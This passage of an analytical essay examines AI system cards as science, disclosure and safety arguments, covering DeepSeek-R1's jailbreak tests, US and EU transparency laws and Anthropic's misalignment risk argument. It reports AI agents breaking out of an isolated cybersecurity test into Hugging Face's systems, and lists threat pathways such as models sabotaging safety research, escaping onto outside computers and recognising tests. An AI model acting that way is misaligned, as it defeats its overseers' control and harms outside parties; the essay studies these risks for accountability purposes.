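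The restricted tier is for material that authors can't share even in confidence. They may mention results from it as background, but they can't use them to argue that a model is below a threshold or fit to release. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this "right-scaling the claim", which means that authors must limit their conclusions to those supported by evidence that others can examine.

A system card might include the sentence "Outside testers found no uplift above the threshold." Uplift is how much more someone can do with a model than without it. Suppose the testers gave one group of novices the model and another group only the internet, and the developer had set the threshold at a 20-point difference between the groups' scores. The group with the model scored 6 points higher.

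| Tier | What the developer shares | What it could then write |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The tasks, grading rules, scores and model version, and the reason for choosing 20 points, with everyone | "Novices using this checkpoint scored 6 points higher than novices using the internet. This is below our threshold of 20, and the materials for repeating the trial are attached." |
| Controlled | The same material, with an independent panel | "In an offline trial of this checkpoint, uplift was below our threshold. An independent panel examined the tasks and scores and found this conclusion adequately supported, with the reservations printed below." |
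| Restricted | Only the claim, and the reasons why nobody else can examine the evidence | "Outside testers looked for uplift before release. We cannot show their work to anyone, and we do not offer it as evidence that the model is below our threshold." |

The original sentence doesn't qualify for full weight in any tier because it leaves out the model version, the trial and what the threshold means.

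Vishwarupe and colleagues describe a similar case involving an imaginary model, Frontier-7B, whose developer tests it on 2,400 prompts about weapons. A panel reviews the test in confidence and finds adequate support for the claim that the model is below the threshold, with three reservations. The automated judge disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a sample of answers, the developer hadn't tested the model with the software that would let it act as an agent, and nobody had checked whether the model recognized that it was being tested. The claim the panel supports is therefore quite narrow. But the imaginary paper's title still describes the model as "Below Critical Capability Threshold" without any of these limits, and many people would read only the title.

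### From conference papers to system cards

These are rules for conference papers, and NeurIPS can enforce them by rejecting a paper or printing a "Restricted Claim" label on it. Nobody can do this to a system card, because the developer doesn't need anyone's approval to publish it. Vishwarupe and colleagues don't propose regulating model releases. They expect companies to cooperate because peer review gives research a legitimacy that a corporate report lacks, but a company content to publish its own card doesn't have that incentive.

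A developer could use the list of claims, the statement of scope and the rule about shrinking a conclusion in a system card without waiting for a panel. Readers can apply the rule too, by asking who else has seen the evidence for each safety conclusion. For example, Anthropic's conclusion from its staff interviews about the pace of research might belong in the controlled tier if the company's external reviewers published a judgment on it. Otherwise it would count only as background.

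A developer still has to use everything it knows when deciding whether to release a model, including things it can't show anyone. The rule limits only what the developer can ask others to believe. If most of a card's claims had been narrowed, the model might still be safe, but readers would have little reason to be confident of that.

### Dangerous tests and trade secrets

The most obvious objection is that publishing some tests would do harm. A good set of questions about growing a virus could teach a reader which steps matter, and a realistic hacking test may contain a working attack. Publication can also spoil a test, because later models may train on the answers.

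Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that scrutiny doesn't require publication. Medical ethics boards examine patients' records, some reviewers assess classified research, and computer emergency teams study software flaws before the public hears of them. A developer could likewise show a dangerous test to a few qualified people, and if it can't, it should claim less.

This answers the objection about secrecy, but it gives up part of the appeal of reproduction, which is that anyone can check a result. Readers learn only that a few people have checked it. The proposed panel would have five to seven members, who would together spend 40 to 60 hours on each paper and take at most five papers in each review cycle of the pilot. They would receive the prompts, the scores and access to the model, but with so little time they would probably judge whether the test was sound rather than repeat it.

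The restricted tier may also give developers a bad incentive. Vishwarupe and colleagues give a live test of whether a model helps with weapons as an example of material for this tier. A developer that ran the most realistic test but could not show it to anyone would have to claim less than one that ran a milder test and shared it, so some might choose tests because they are easy to share. A careful developer would run both, using the realistic test to make its own decision and the milder one to persuade others.

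Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding evidence. A competitor would learn little about how to build a model from a list of prompts or the reason for a threshold, though it would learn more from a reward model or the training settings. The Oxford proposal lets authors leave the public tier because of security, privacy, misuse or legal risks, but it doesn't list commercial value as a reason. A company with proprietary but harmless test software could ask for review by a single expert instead of the full panel, and so keep the software secret from competitors.

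Some companies might stop submitting papers if the conference imposed these conditions. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that when a company can't support a safety claim even in confidence, "that is information about the claim". The lack of support may also reflect legal caution, and whatever the reason, outsiders have no more evidence than before.

### DeepSeek-R1 in *Nature*

The Chinese company DeepSeek has put a major model through journal review. It released its reasoning model R1 with a preprint in January 2025, and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper on September 17. R1 was apparently the first major language model to go through peer review, according to *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a *Nature* news report reprinted in Scientific American. R1 is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. By the time the paper appeared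 in *Nature*, people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

In response to the referees' comments, DeepSeek's researchers cut back on language in the paper that made R1 sound human, and they clarified technical details, including the kinds of data they had trained it on and its safety. According to press reports, researchers at OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In exchanges with the referees, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but acknowledged that they had trained its base model on web pages, some of which contained text written by AI.

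Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, told the magazine that he couldn't be completely sure DeepSeek hadn't used OpenAI's examples. But other laboratories had tried DeepSeek's training method, and their results suggested that it worked well enough without those examples. This is useful evidence that DeepSeek didn't need to copy, but it can't establish whether DeepSeek did.

The supplement to the DeepSeek-AI Team's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) includes an experiment on the same question. The researchers took a small model released in August 2024, before OpenAI's first reasoning model existed, so it could not have trained on that model's reasoning. After reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), the small model solved 22.3% of the problems in a 2024 high-school mathematics competition, compared with 7.9% for its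 standard instruction-trained version.

The supplement also contains details that developers often leave out of system cards. The researchers give examples of their test prompts, the maximum length of an answer and the number of attempts at each question, which was 64 on some tests. To keep test questions out of the training data, they removed any text that shared a ten-word sequence with a question or its solution. This eliminated about six million texts in mathematics alone. They admit that this method would have missed a paraphrased question.

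The safety tests show most clearly what open weights add. In DeepSeek's own chat service, if a user's message matches a list of keywords, a second model reviews the exchange and may retract the answer. The DeepSeek-AI Team tested R1 with and without this filter. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, R1 got a safety score of 89.3% with the filter and 35.0% without it. In the company's own jailbreak tests, 4.3% of R1's responses were unsafe with the filter and 85.9% without it. For closed models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, the researchers could measure only the combined effect of the model and whatever filters its developer had added.

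Anyone with enough computing power can run HarmBench on R1 without the filter and see whether they also get about 35%. They can check DeepSeek's explanation that R1 did badly mainly on intellectual property, where it would, for instance, write out song lyrics when asked. They can also retrain the model to see how easily its refusals disappear, or study its internal calculations. A downloaded copy doesn't change, so they could do this years later. Readers of the Opus 5.5 card have no comparable option.

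Open weights don't make every result reproducible, though. To repeat the jailbreak test, an outsider would also need DeepSeek's 1,120 in-house questions and its 2,232 jailbreak templates. A particular version of GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's closed models, judged the answers. If OpenAI withdrew that version, nobody could repeat the scoring exactly, even if R1 were still available.

Peer review left other gaps. In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a researcher in AI governance complains that the main text covers the training data in one sentence, and that even the 83-page supplement omits where the data came from and whether DeepSeek had the right to use it. The researcher also calls the safety evaluation thorough but static, whereas real attackers change their approach when one fails. This criticism seems fair, because DeepSeek tried thousands of jailbreaks but drew them from a fixed collection.

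R1 is also an easier case than Mythos Preview. DeepSeek's safety assessment covered its filter, public benchmarks, in-house questions, 50 languages and jailbreaks. It did not include a trial of whether R1 could help someone make a biological weapon, and it concluded only that the unfiltered model had a "moderate" level of safety. So *Nature*'s referees didn't have to decide how to handle a claim that a model was below a dangerous threshold when the authors couldn't publish the evidence. R1's openness also means that anyone can use it without its filter, not only researchers testing it.

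### Speed, and the limits of peer review

*Nature* published the R1 paper eight months after DeepSeek released the model, too late for the review to affect the release. A company that waited for journal review before releasing a model would fall behind its competitors. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 only three weeks after Fable 5.1.

Part of the Oxford proposal is quicker. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that authors would need several hours to list their safety claims and the scope of each, so a developer could do this before release. A full review could come later, as it did for R1. It would still be useful then because developers often justify a new model by comparing it with an old one. If reviewers found a mistake in the tests of Mythos 5.1, readers would also have to reconsider Anthropic's conclusions about Opus 5.5.

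A more basic objection is that peer review doesn't guarantee reproducible results either. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, describe attempts to check published work in several fields. In economics, researchers could reproduce only 14 of 62 empirical studies from one journal. In psychology, a large project repeated 100 studies with new data, and 36% gave a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. In cancer biology, a project set out to repeat 193 experiments from influential papers and completed 50, in which the effects were on average 85% smaller than originally reported.

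It would therefore be unfair to dismiss system cards merely because they weren't published in a journal. But these failures are a poor defense of the cards, because other researchers found them only when they had enough material to repeat the experiments. In the cancer project, only 2% of the studies had open data, and none came with a protocol detailed enough to follow. Outsiders trying to repeat a developer's private tests face much the same problem.

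Outside checks matter more when a claim affects policy, as a case from economics shows. In 2010, Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that annual growth falls by about two percentage points once a country's external debt reaches 60% of its GDP. Supporters of austerity in Europe used the finding to argue for spending cuts. Governments had already been cutting for years by the time other researchers tried to repeat the analysis and found missing data and errors in the calculations. The corrected figures showed no consistent trend across the countries.

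Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams recommend that AI researchers use larger samples, publish negative results and register their predictions before running an experiment. Registration would suit secret tests particularly well, because a developer could publish its threshold in advance without revealing any questions. Readers would then know that the developer hadn't moved the threshold after seeing the score.

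## The view that a system card is a disclosure to regulators, customers and investors

Since January 2026, California law has required the biggest AI companies to publish their safety frameworks, follow them, and publicly justify any material change, such as moving a threshold, within 30 days. They must also publish a report with each new model, and the state can seek penalties for misleading statements about catastrophic risk. People who see a system card as a disclosure have duties like these in mind. They compare it to a food label or a company's accounts, which people use to make decisions even though few of them could check the figures.

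Judged as a disclosure, a system card has to come out before its readers make their decisions, contain the information they need, avoid misleading them, and give them something they can act on. Outsiders don't need to be able to rerun its tests. Suppose a developer publishes a complete, reproducible trial of how much its model helps with dangerous biology, but does so six months after release. The trial would largely satisfy a scientist, but it would come too late for a customer who signed up in the first week. If another developer writes on release day, "We have not tested how this model behaves when it operates other software," there is no experiment to reproduce, but a bank could use the statement to decide whether to connect the model to its payment system.

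Accurate figures can also fail this test. thezvi complains that Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon compared the model with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. Even if every score were reproducible, these comparisons would still mislead a customer deciding whether to upgrade.

### The late and missing cards of April 2025

Before any law applied to system cards, developers published them by custom and because they had promised to. In July 2023, Google and OpenAI were among the companies that told the White House they would publish a report on every significant new model, but both left gaps in their reporting in the spring of 2025.

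Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users on March 25 and published a model card about three weeks later. It had told the news site TechCrunch that the first release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was not a frontier model and so would not get a separate card.

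Google's reason is weak, because people were using the model during those three weeks, and calling it experimental didn't reduce what they needed to know about it. OpenAI's reason is stronger, because a model that adds no new danger may need little new documentation. But GPT-4.1 was better than its predecessor GPT-4o at some things, including coding, so a reader could reasonably have wanted a page explaining why the earlier safety results still held.

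The delay matters a great deal in a disclosure, though it would hardly matter in a purely scientific report, since a sound result is just as sound three weeks later. California's legislature gave inconsistent reporting as a reason to make reports compulsory. It found that the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public.

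### What California requires

The resulting law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes it as a "very light-touch" law that relies on transparency, and as a much narrower successor to a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, includes the law's text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

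SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a "transparency report" by the time it releases such a model or a substantially modified version. Every report must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions, the company's website and a way to contact the company. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and any other steps it took to follow its safety framework.

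A developer can put all of this in a system card, which then legally counts as the report. But the law requires little content. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model escaping control. Most of what Anthropic publishes about mental health, political even-handedness or model welfare therefore goes beyond the law's requirements. So does most detail about method, because the law requires only summaries. A card as short as the five pages on GPT-5.1 might comply, though it would probably score badly under STREAM, the reporting standard for biological and chemical tests.

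The rule against false statements is stronger. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it is following its own framework. The rule exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which apply only to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that the law gives nobody else a right to sue for noncompliance, although whistleblowers can sue over retaliation. For a company just above the revenue threshold for large developers, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue.

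A developer may redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A reader of a properly redacted report should therefore at least know that something is missing. But if a company leaves a test out of its summary from the start, there is no redaction to tell the reader about it.

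SB 53 might not have prevented either of the lapses of 2025. The law doesn't count sharing a model with outsiders as a release if the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Google could have claimed that exception for an "experimental" release, though the claim would have been weak for a model open to the public. OpenAI's argument about GPT-4.1 would now depend on how much computing power went into the model, which developers seldom publish. Each large developer describes in its framework how it decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new report. The legislature seems to have recognized that it can be hard to tell which models the law covers. When the state's Department of Technology recommends updates to the law's definitions each year, it must consider whether outsiders can verify which models they cover.

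The public also doesn't see some of the information about risks. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed negotiated amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. The amendments brought the act close to California's SB 53. It requires the same basic contents in a transparency report as SB 53, as listed in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026),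 and has a similar ban on materially false or misleading statements.

The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%. The original maximums were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York also adds a filing requirement of its own. Before a large developer develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, it must give the Department of Financial Services a statement of its identity, its contact details and, if it is privately held, its owners, as Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains. The state can use this statement to identify whom to pursue, but it includes no information about the model. Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to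 AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

In the European Union, the regulator and the public read different reports. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a company sends a model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The company must explain in the report why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would undermine that reasoning. It must also include random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from its evaluations. None of the public reports that Reed and colleagues graded gave an example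 question, so the AI Office should know more than the public about what the evaluations contained.

The company publishes a summary of this report only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. This could make sense on the disclosure view, since a regulator can use details that would overwhelm a customer or help an attacker. The public card may therefore be a poor guide to what the company has disclosed.

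| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| What the public gets | A transparency report, which can be a system card | A transparency report | A summary of the model report, where necessary |
| What officials get | Summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports | A statement of ownership, and incident reports | The model report, and incident reports |
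| When the model's report is due | By release | On release | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the company sends an interim report first |
| What a developer may remove | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details, with an explanation | Grounds include trade secrets and public safety | From the public summary, sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards. From the AI Office's copy, only what national security law requires |
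| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher |

Of these penalties, only the European one increases with the company's size. It also applies when a company gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. Neither American law has a general penalty for incomplete answers, although leaving out something important can make a statement misleading.

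### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

Within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it. The dispute was partly over a sentence in a system card (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it placed in the "high" category for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The framework calls for special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards. If it did, the release violated SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

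OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It admitted the wording was ambiguous and pointed to the system card, where it had explained that the safeguards are necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability, but also that it has no definitive test for it. The company had relied on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

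The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

A scientist would want to know whether the model had long-range autonomy, which nobody could settle without a better test. The Attorney General would have the easier task of establishing what the framework required, whether OpenAI did it, and whether the company's statements were reasonable and in good faith. A statement about the model's autonomy could be reasonable even if it was wrong, and OpenAI could have broken the law even if the statement was right, if the framework required the safeguards anyway.

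The card's role in the dispute complicates the disclosure view, because OpenAI used the card both to show that it had complied and to explain what complying meant. The explanation came out with the model, so nobody outside OpenAI could challenge it before the release. If the explanation materially changed the framework, SB 53 would require OpenAI to publish the revised framework with a justification. OpenAI's position is that the explanation only clarified what the framework had always meant, in which case it would have no such duty.

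The Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating, so Nolan could report only an allegation and a denial. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. A company can choose its own safety plan and change it whenever it likes, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

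A later complaint from state officials concerned OpenAI's conduct. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. In a letter released by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), officials from several states faulted OpenAI for failing to confirm that its "secure and isolated" testing environment was secure or isolated. A company can make that mistake without publishing anything, but if a developer said in a system card that its dangerous tests ran in isolation, the same facts could make the statement false. The developer's defense would then depend on whether it had checked that the tests were isolated.

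### What a customer can do with a card

Customers have a more practical interest in a card than regulators do. In November 2026, OpenAI published a model card for an image classifier that helps online platforms find images of child sexual abuse. Platforms already use digital fingerprints to recognize images that investigators have seen before. The classifier estimates whether a new image shows abuse and gives it a score. Each platform chooses the score at which it sends an image to a human reviewer or blocks it.

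Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that before the card, platforms relied on fewer than a handful of such classifiers, whose makers published very little about how well they worked. Margaret Mitchell, the first author of the original model card proposal, is a co-author of the paper.

The card gives substantial detail on how the classifier trades precision against recall. Precision is the share of flagged images that show abuse, and recall is the share of abuse images that the classifier flags. A platform that lowers its cutoff for flagging will usually find more abuse, but its reviewers will also have to check more innocent images. Without the figures, the platform has to guess where to set the cutoff. Rodriguez and colleagues say such information also helps a platform decide when to bring in human reviewers.

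OpenAI announced that, in a test on images from live services, human reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's alerts as previously unknown abuse material, according to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*. A platform that expected 1,000 alerts a week could plan for about 280 that its reviewers would not confirm. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that OpenAI also said the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing system while finding about as much abuse. This comparison is less useful to other platforms, which may not use that system.

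The most useful figures are probably the least flattering. The classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. A platform that knows this can add human review or a second tool, and press OpenAI to improve the classifier. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* had argued that a team can't build adequate safeguards around a system without knowing its gaps.

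A platform would struggle to discover this gap by itself. It can work out the classifier's precision from its reviewers' decisions, but not the classifier's recall, because images the classifier misses may never reach a reviewer. The breakdown by race is also what Mitchell and colleagues wanted from model cards.

Almost nobody could reproduce these results, because OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on restricted material from past cases, through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and possessing such images is a crime in most countries. By the scientific standard, the 61.3% is a company's unverified claim, but a platform can reasonably act on it. The extra review protects children if the figure is right and wastes some reviewers' time if it is wrong. OpenAI also had little reason to invent a result that makes its product look bad. The case for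 relying on the 72% is weaker because that figure helps sell the classifier, though a platform can compare it with its own reviewers' findings.

Rodriguez and colleagues caution that the gap matters only if the test images resemble images from actual use, and that American racial categories are a poor measure of how people look. They add that other companies' classifiers may have the same fault or a worse one, but nobody can compare them because their makers publish no cards. A careless customer might choose a rival product because it has no published faults.

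Disclosure laws for frontier models can't be expected to fill that gap either. SB 53 applies only to models designed for general use, so it doesn't cover a classifier with a single task. Tech Policy Press suggests that cards became common elsewhere because many developers were competing for customers who wanted to know what they were getting. The market for child-safety tools is highly concentrated, so their makers faced little of that pressure.

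### What investors can sue over

SB 53 adds little to the legal protection investors already have. Under the law, a fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count toward the property damage that can make an incident catastrophic. An American investor who feels misled by a system card would more likely turn to Rule 10b-5, the general ban on securities fraud, which covers private companies as well as listed ones. The investor would have to show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false or misleading statement, and that relying on it caused a loss. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would very likely consider it important.

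A scientist can judge whether a result is true and supported by the evidence without knowing what its author was thinking, but the author's state of mind can decide a case under Rule 10b-5. If a developer honestly reported that a model could not write working attacks on software, and the model later did so, the result would be wrong but the company would not have committed fraud. The rules are stricter for the registration document a company files to offer shares to the public. Investors can generally hold the company liable for a material falsehood in that document, even an honest mistake.

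The law can also require a company to disclose evidence that a scientist would consider too weak to publish. Matrixx, an American drug company, received reports that some users of its cold remedy Zicam had lost their sense of smell. When investors sued because it had not told them, Matrixx argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant. In 2011 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected statistical significance as a general test, because investors may reasonably care about a danger before anyone has proved it. By the same reasoning, three alarming incidents with a model could matter to investors even though no journal would accept them as evidence of a trend.

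Many of the most important sentences in a system card are opinions, such as a judgment that the risk from misalignment is "low". In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a share offering, the Supreme Court held that a company may be liable to investors even for an opinion it sincerely holds, if it leaves out facts about the basis for the opinion and the omission makes the opinion misleading. A developer that called the risk low without having examined it, or over the objections of its own specialists, might mislead readers about the basis for that judgment. The Court's rule is close to the one that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose for safety claims, except that a court acts only after someone has lost money and sued.

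Liability can discourage disclosure too. In *Macquarie* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone doesn't violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, but that a half-truth can. A developer that publishes no card therefore risks less under that rule than one that publishes only its encouraging results. A cautious lawyer might ask for either a fuller card or a shorter one. Rodriguez and colleagues name fear of criticism and liability as a major obstacle to openness inside companies.

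### Labels that nobody checks

The main weakness of the disclosure view is that a duty to disclose doesn't make a disclosure true. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in laws that make developers describe their training data, mainly California's AB 2013 and the EU's AI Act. Much of its argument applies equally to system cards. It identifies three fallacies, each a failure to notice a gap between a law's stated aims and its effects.

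The specification gap is the gap between a law's purpose and the information it requires. People who want to know whether a model was trained on their personal details would need some way to search the training data, and no law that Shen and colleagues examined gives them one. Instead they get a general description, such as the passage in OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini that attributes the training data to the public internet, partners, and users and human trainers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index of how open developers are, gave that passage a 0 for explaining how OpenAI acquired the data. SB 53 has a similar gap, because it is meant to give the public accurate information about catastrophic risk but relies on a summary written by the developer.

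Food labels, which inspired many proposals for AI transparency, show the enforcement gap most clearly. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) randomly sampled food products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, both later gave up random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Competitors sometimes sue one another, as POM Wonderful did with Coca-Cola over a drink marketed as pomegranate juice, but federal law gives consumers no right to sue over misleading labels.

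Shen and colleagues want a law to name one responsible agency, give it enough resources, and set penalties in proportion to the violation. AB 2013 names no agency, and the state would probably have to enforce it through a general unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. SB 53 makes the Attorney General responsible and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It also protects employees who work on safety incidents if they report violations to the Attorney General, and it makes companies keep the unredacted text of their reports. These provisions would help an investigator who already suspected a violation, but they don't assign anyone to check a card that nobody has complained about, which is why some laws also require outside audits.

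Disclosures about AI would also be harder to check than food labels. The FDA could buy a product in a shop and measure the vitamins without the manufacturer's help. California could buy access to Claude Opus 5.5, but it could not learn from that whether AI had doubled the pace of research inside Anthropic. Shen and colleagues point out that government agencies have few or no AI experts, whereas the food agencies have many scientists and still can't afford to verify most labels.

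The impact gap appears when a disclosure is accurate but changes nothing. American home buyers can receive 50 different forms with a federal loan, yet predatory lending continues. Few customers will read the whole Argon safety report. Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofit groups who can explain them to everyone else. The Midas Project did this when it compared OpenAI's release with the company's framework. But even well-informed customers need a better product to switch to, and the cards can't help them much with that choice if every leading model carries similar risk.

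Companies may also learn to disclose in ways that protect them without informing anyone. After a US law required labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more foods listed it as an ingredient, because companies faced less risk from declaring too much than too little. A developer could do something similar by saying it "cannot rule out" every dangerous capability. Google said this about several thresholds in the Argon report and says it added safeguards in response, so the warnings required extra work and were probably informative. If developers used the phrase for every model without changing their safeguards, it would almost never be false, but customers would learn nothing from it.

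## The view that a system card is a developer's argument for release

Some readers treat a system card as the developer's argument that release is acceptable, and they judge it by how easily a critic can find and attack its premises. More than anything else in the card, they want an explanation of why the developer released the model. A developer that writes "cannot rule out" beside every danger has disclosed something true but hasn't given that explanation.

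Critics can examine much of the developer's argument using only the public text. If a developer argues that a model is safe because it behaved well in tests, any reader can ask whether the model recognized that it was being tested. Such questions can also help the developer. If a company releases a dangerous model, most of its employees may sincerely believe the model is safe, based on evidence that an outsider could have shown to be weak.

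### Safety cases

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power call a formal argument of this kind a safety case. Its main claim is that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Sub-claims together support it, and each has its own evidence. For a lift, the main claim might be that the car won't fall. The sub-claims might be that the cable can hold ten times the normal load, and that an emergency brake will stop the car if the cable snaps. A strength test would support the claim about the cable, and a drop test would support the claim about the brake.

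An argument laid out like this can reveal faults that the tests miss. If the cable and the brake are attached to the same beam, each could pass its test, but a crack in the beam would still make both fail. A critic who sees the argument can ask about the beam without repeating either test.

In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi (2026) examined eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and concluded that they work as safety cases, though they rarely use the name. He wants readers to be able to trace a measured behavior to a safety claim, then to the safeguards, and then to the remaining risk. In its report on the model Muse Spark, for example, Meta said that the model had probably reached a high-risk category in chemistry and biology before safeguards were applied, but argued that several layers of safeguards made the remaining risk acceptable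 in its assistant, Meta AI. A critic can see that the release decision depends on those safeguards and focus on how Meta tested them.

OpenAI made its reasoning harder to follow in the GPT-4o system card. It rated the model's overall risk "medium" because persuasion, the highest-rated risk on its scorecard, was medium. Samadi warns that readers may remember such a label and forget how the company reached it.

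### The argument in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains a much more explicit argument, in eight numbered claims about misalignment. The report covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model, called Model 2, that Anthropic uses only internally. The company considers eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, including sabotaging safety research, escaping onto outside computers and undermining decisions in major governments.

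Anthropic divides naturally occurring misalignment into three types. Known misalignment is the kind it has reason to think its models already have. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, appearing across a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. The risk from each type is a product of three quantities:

risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm expected if it does × share of that harm that nobody prevents

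The three products add up to the risk from the eight pathways. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi observes that this is true by definition and doubts that it helps much, because nobody can measure the quantities. But the formula does show what most of the claims are for. For example, known misalignment certainly exists, so Anthropic has to argue that it would do little harm (Claim 2) and that safeguards would probably prevent the worst outcomes (Claim 5).

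The objections in the table come from thezvi and from *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, a guide to the argument on the forum LessWrong.

| Claim | What Anthropic argues | An objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models probably can't do much in secret | A model that could might also recognize the tests for it |
| 2 | Known misalignment would do little catastrophic harm | Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of one incident involving Mythos 5 |
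| 3 | Severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about is very unlikely | Evaluation awareness may undermine the alignment tests more than Anthropic allows |
| 4 | Unknown context-dependent misalignment would do little harm | The support is mostly Anthropic's past experience |
| 5 | Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Signs of serious misalignment may look like the minor kinds Anthropic already tolerates |
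| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | If nobody noticed the misalignment, nobody is likely to have prevented the harm |
| 7 | The eight pathways cover the important dangers | They are only the dangers Anthropic thought of |
| 8 | The risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low | This relies partly on a guess about people's motives |

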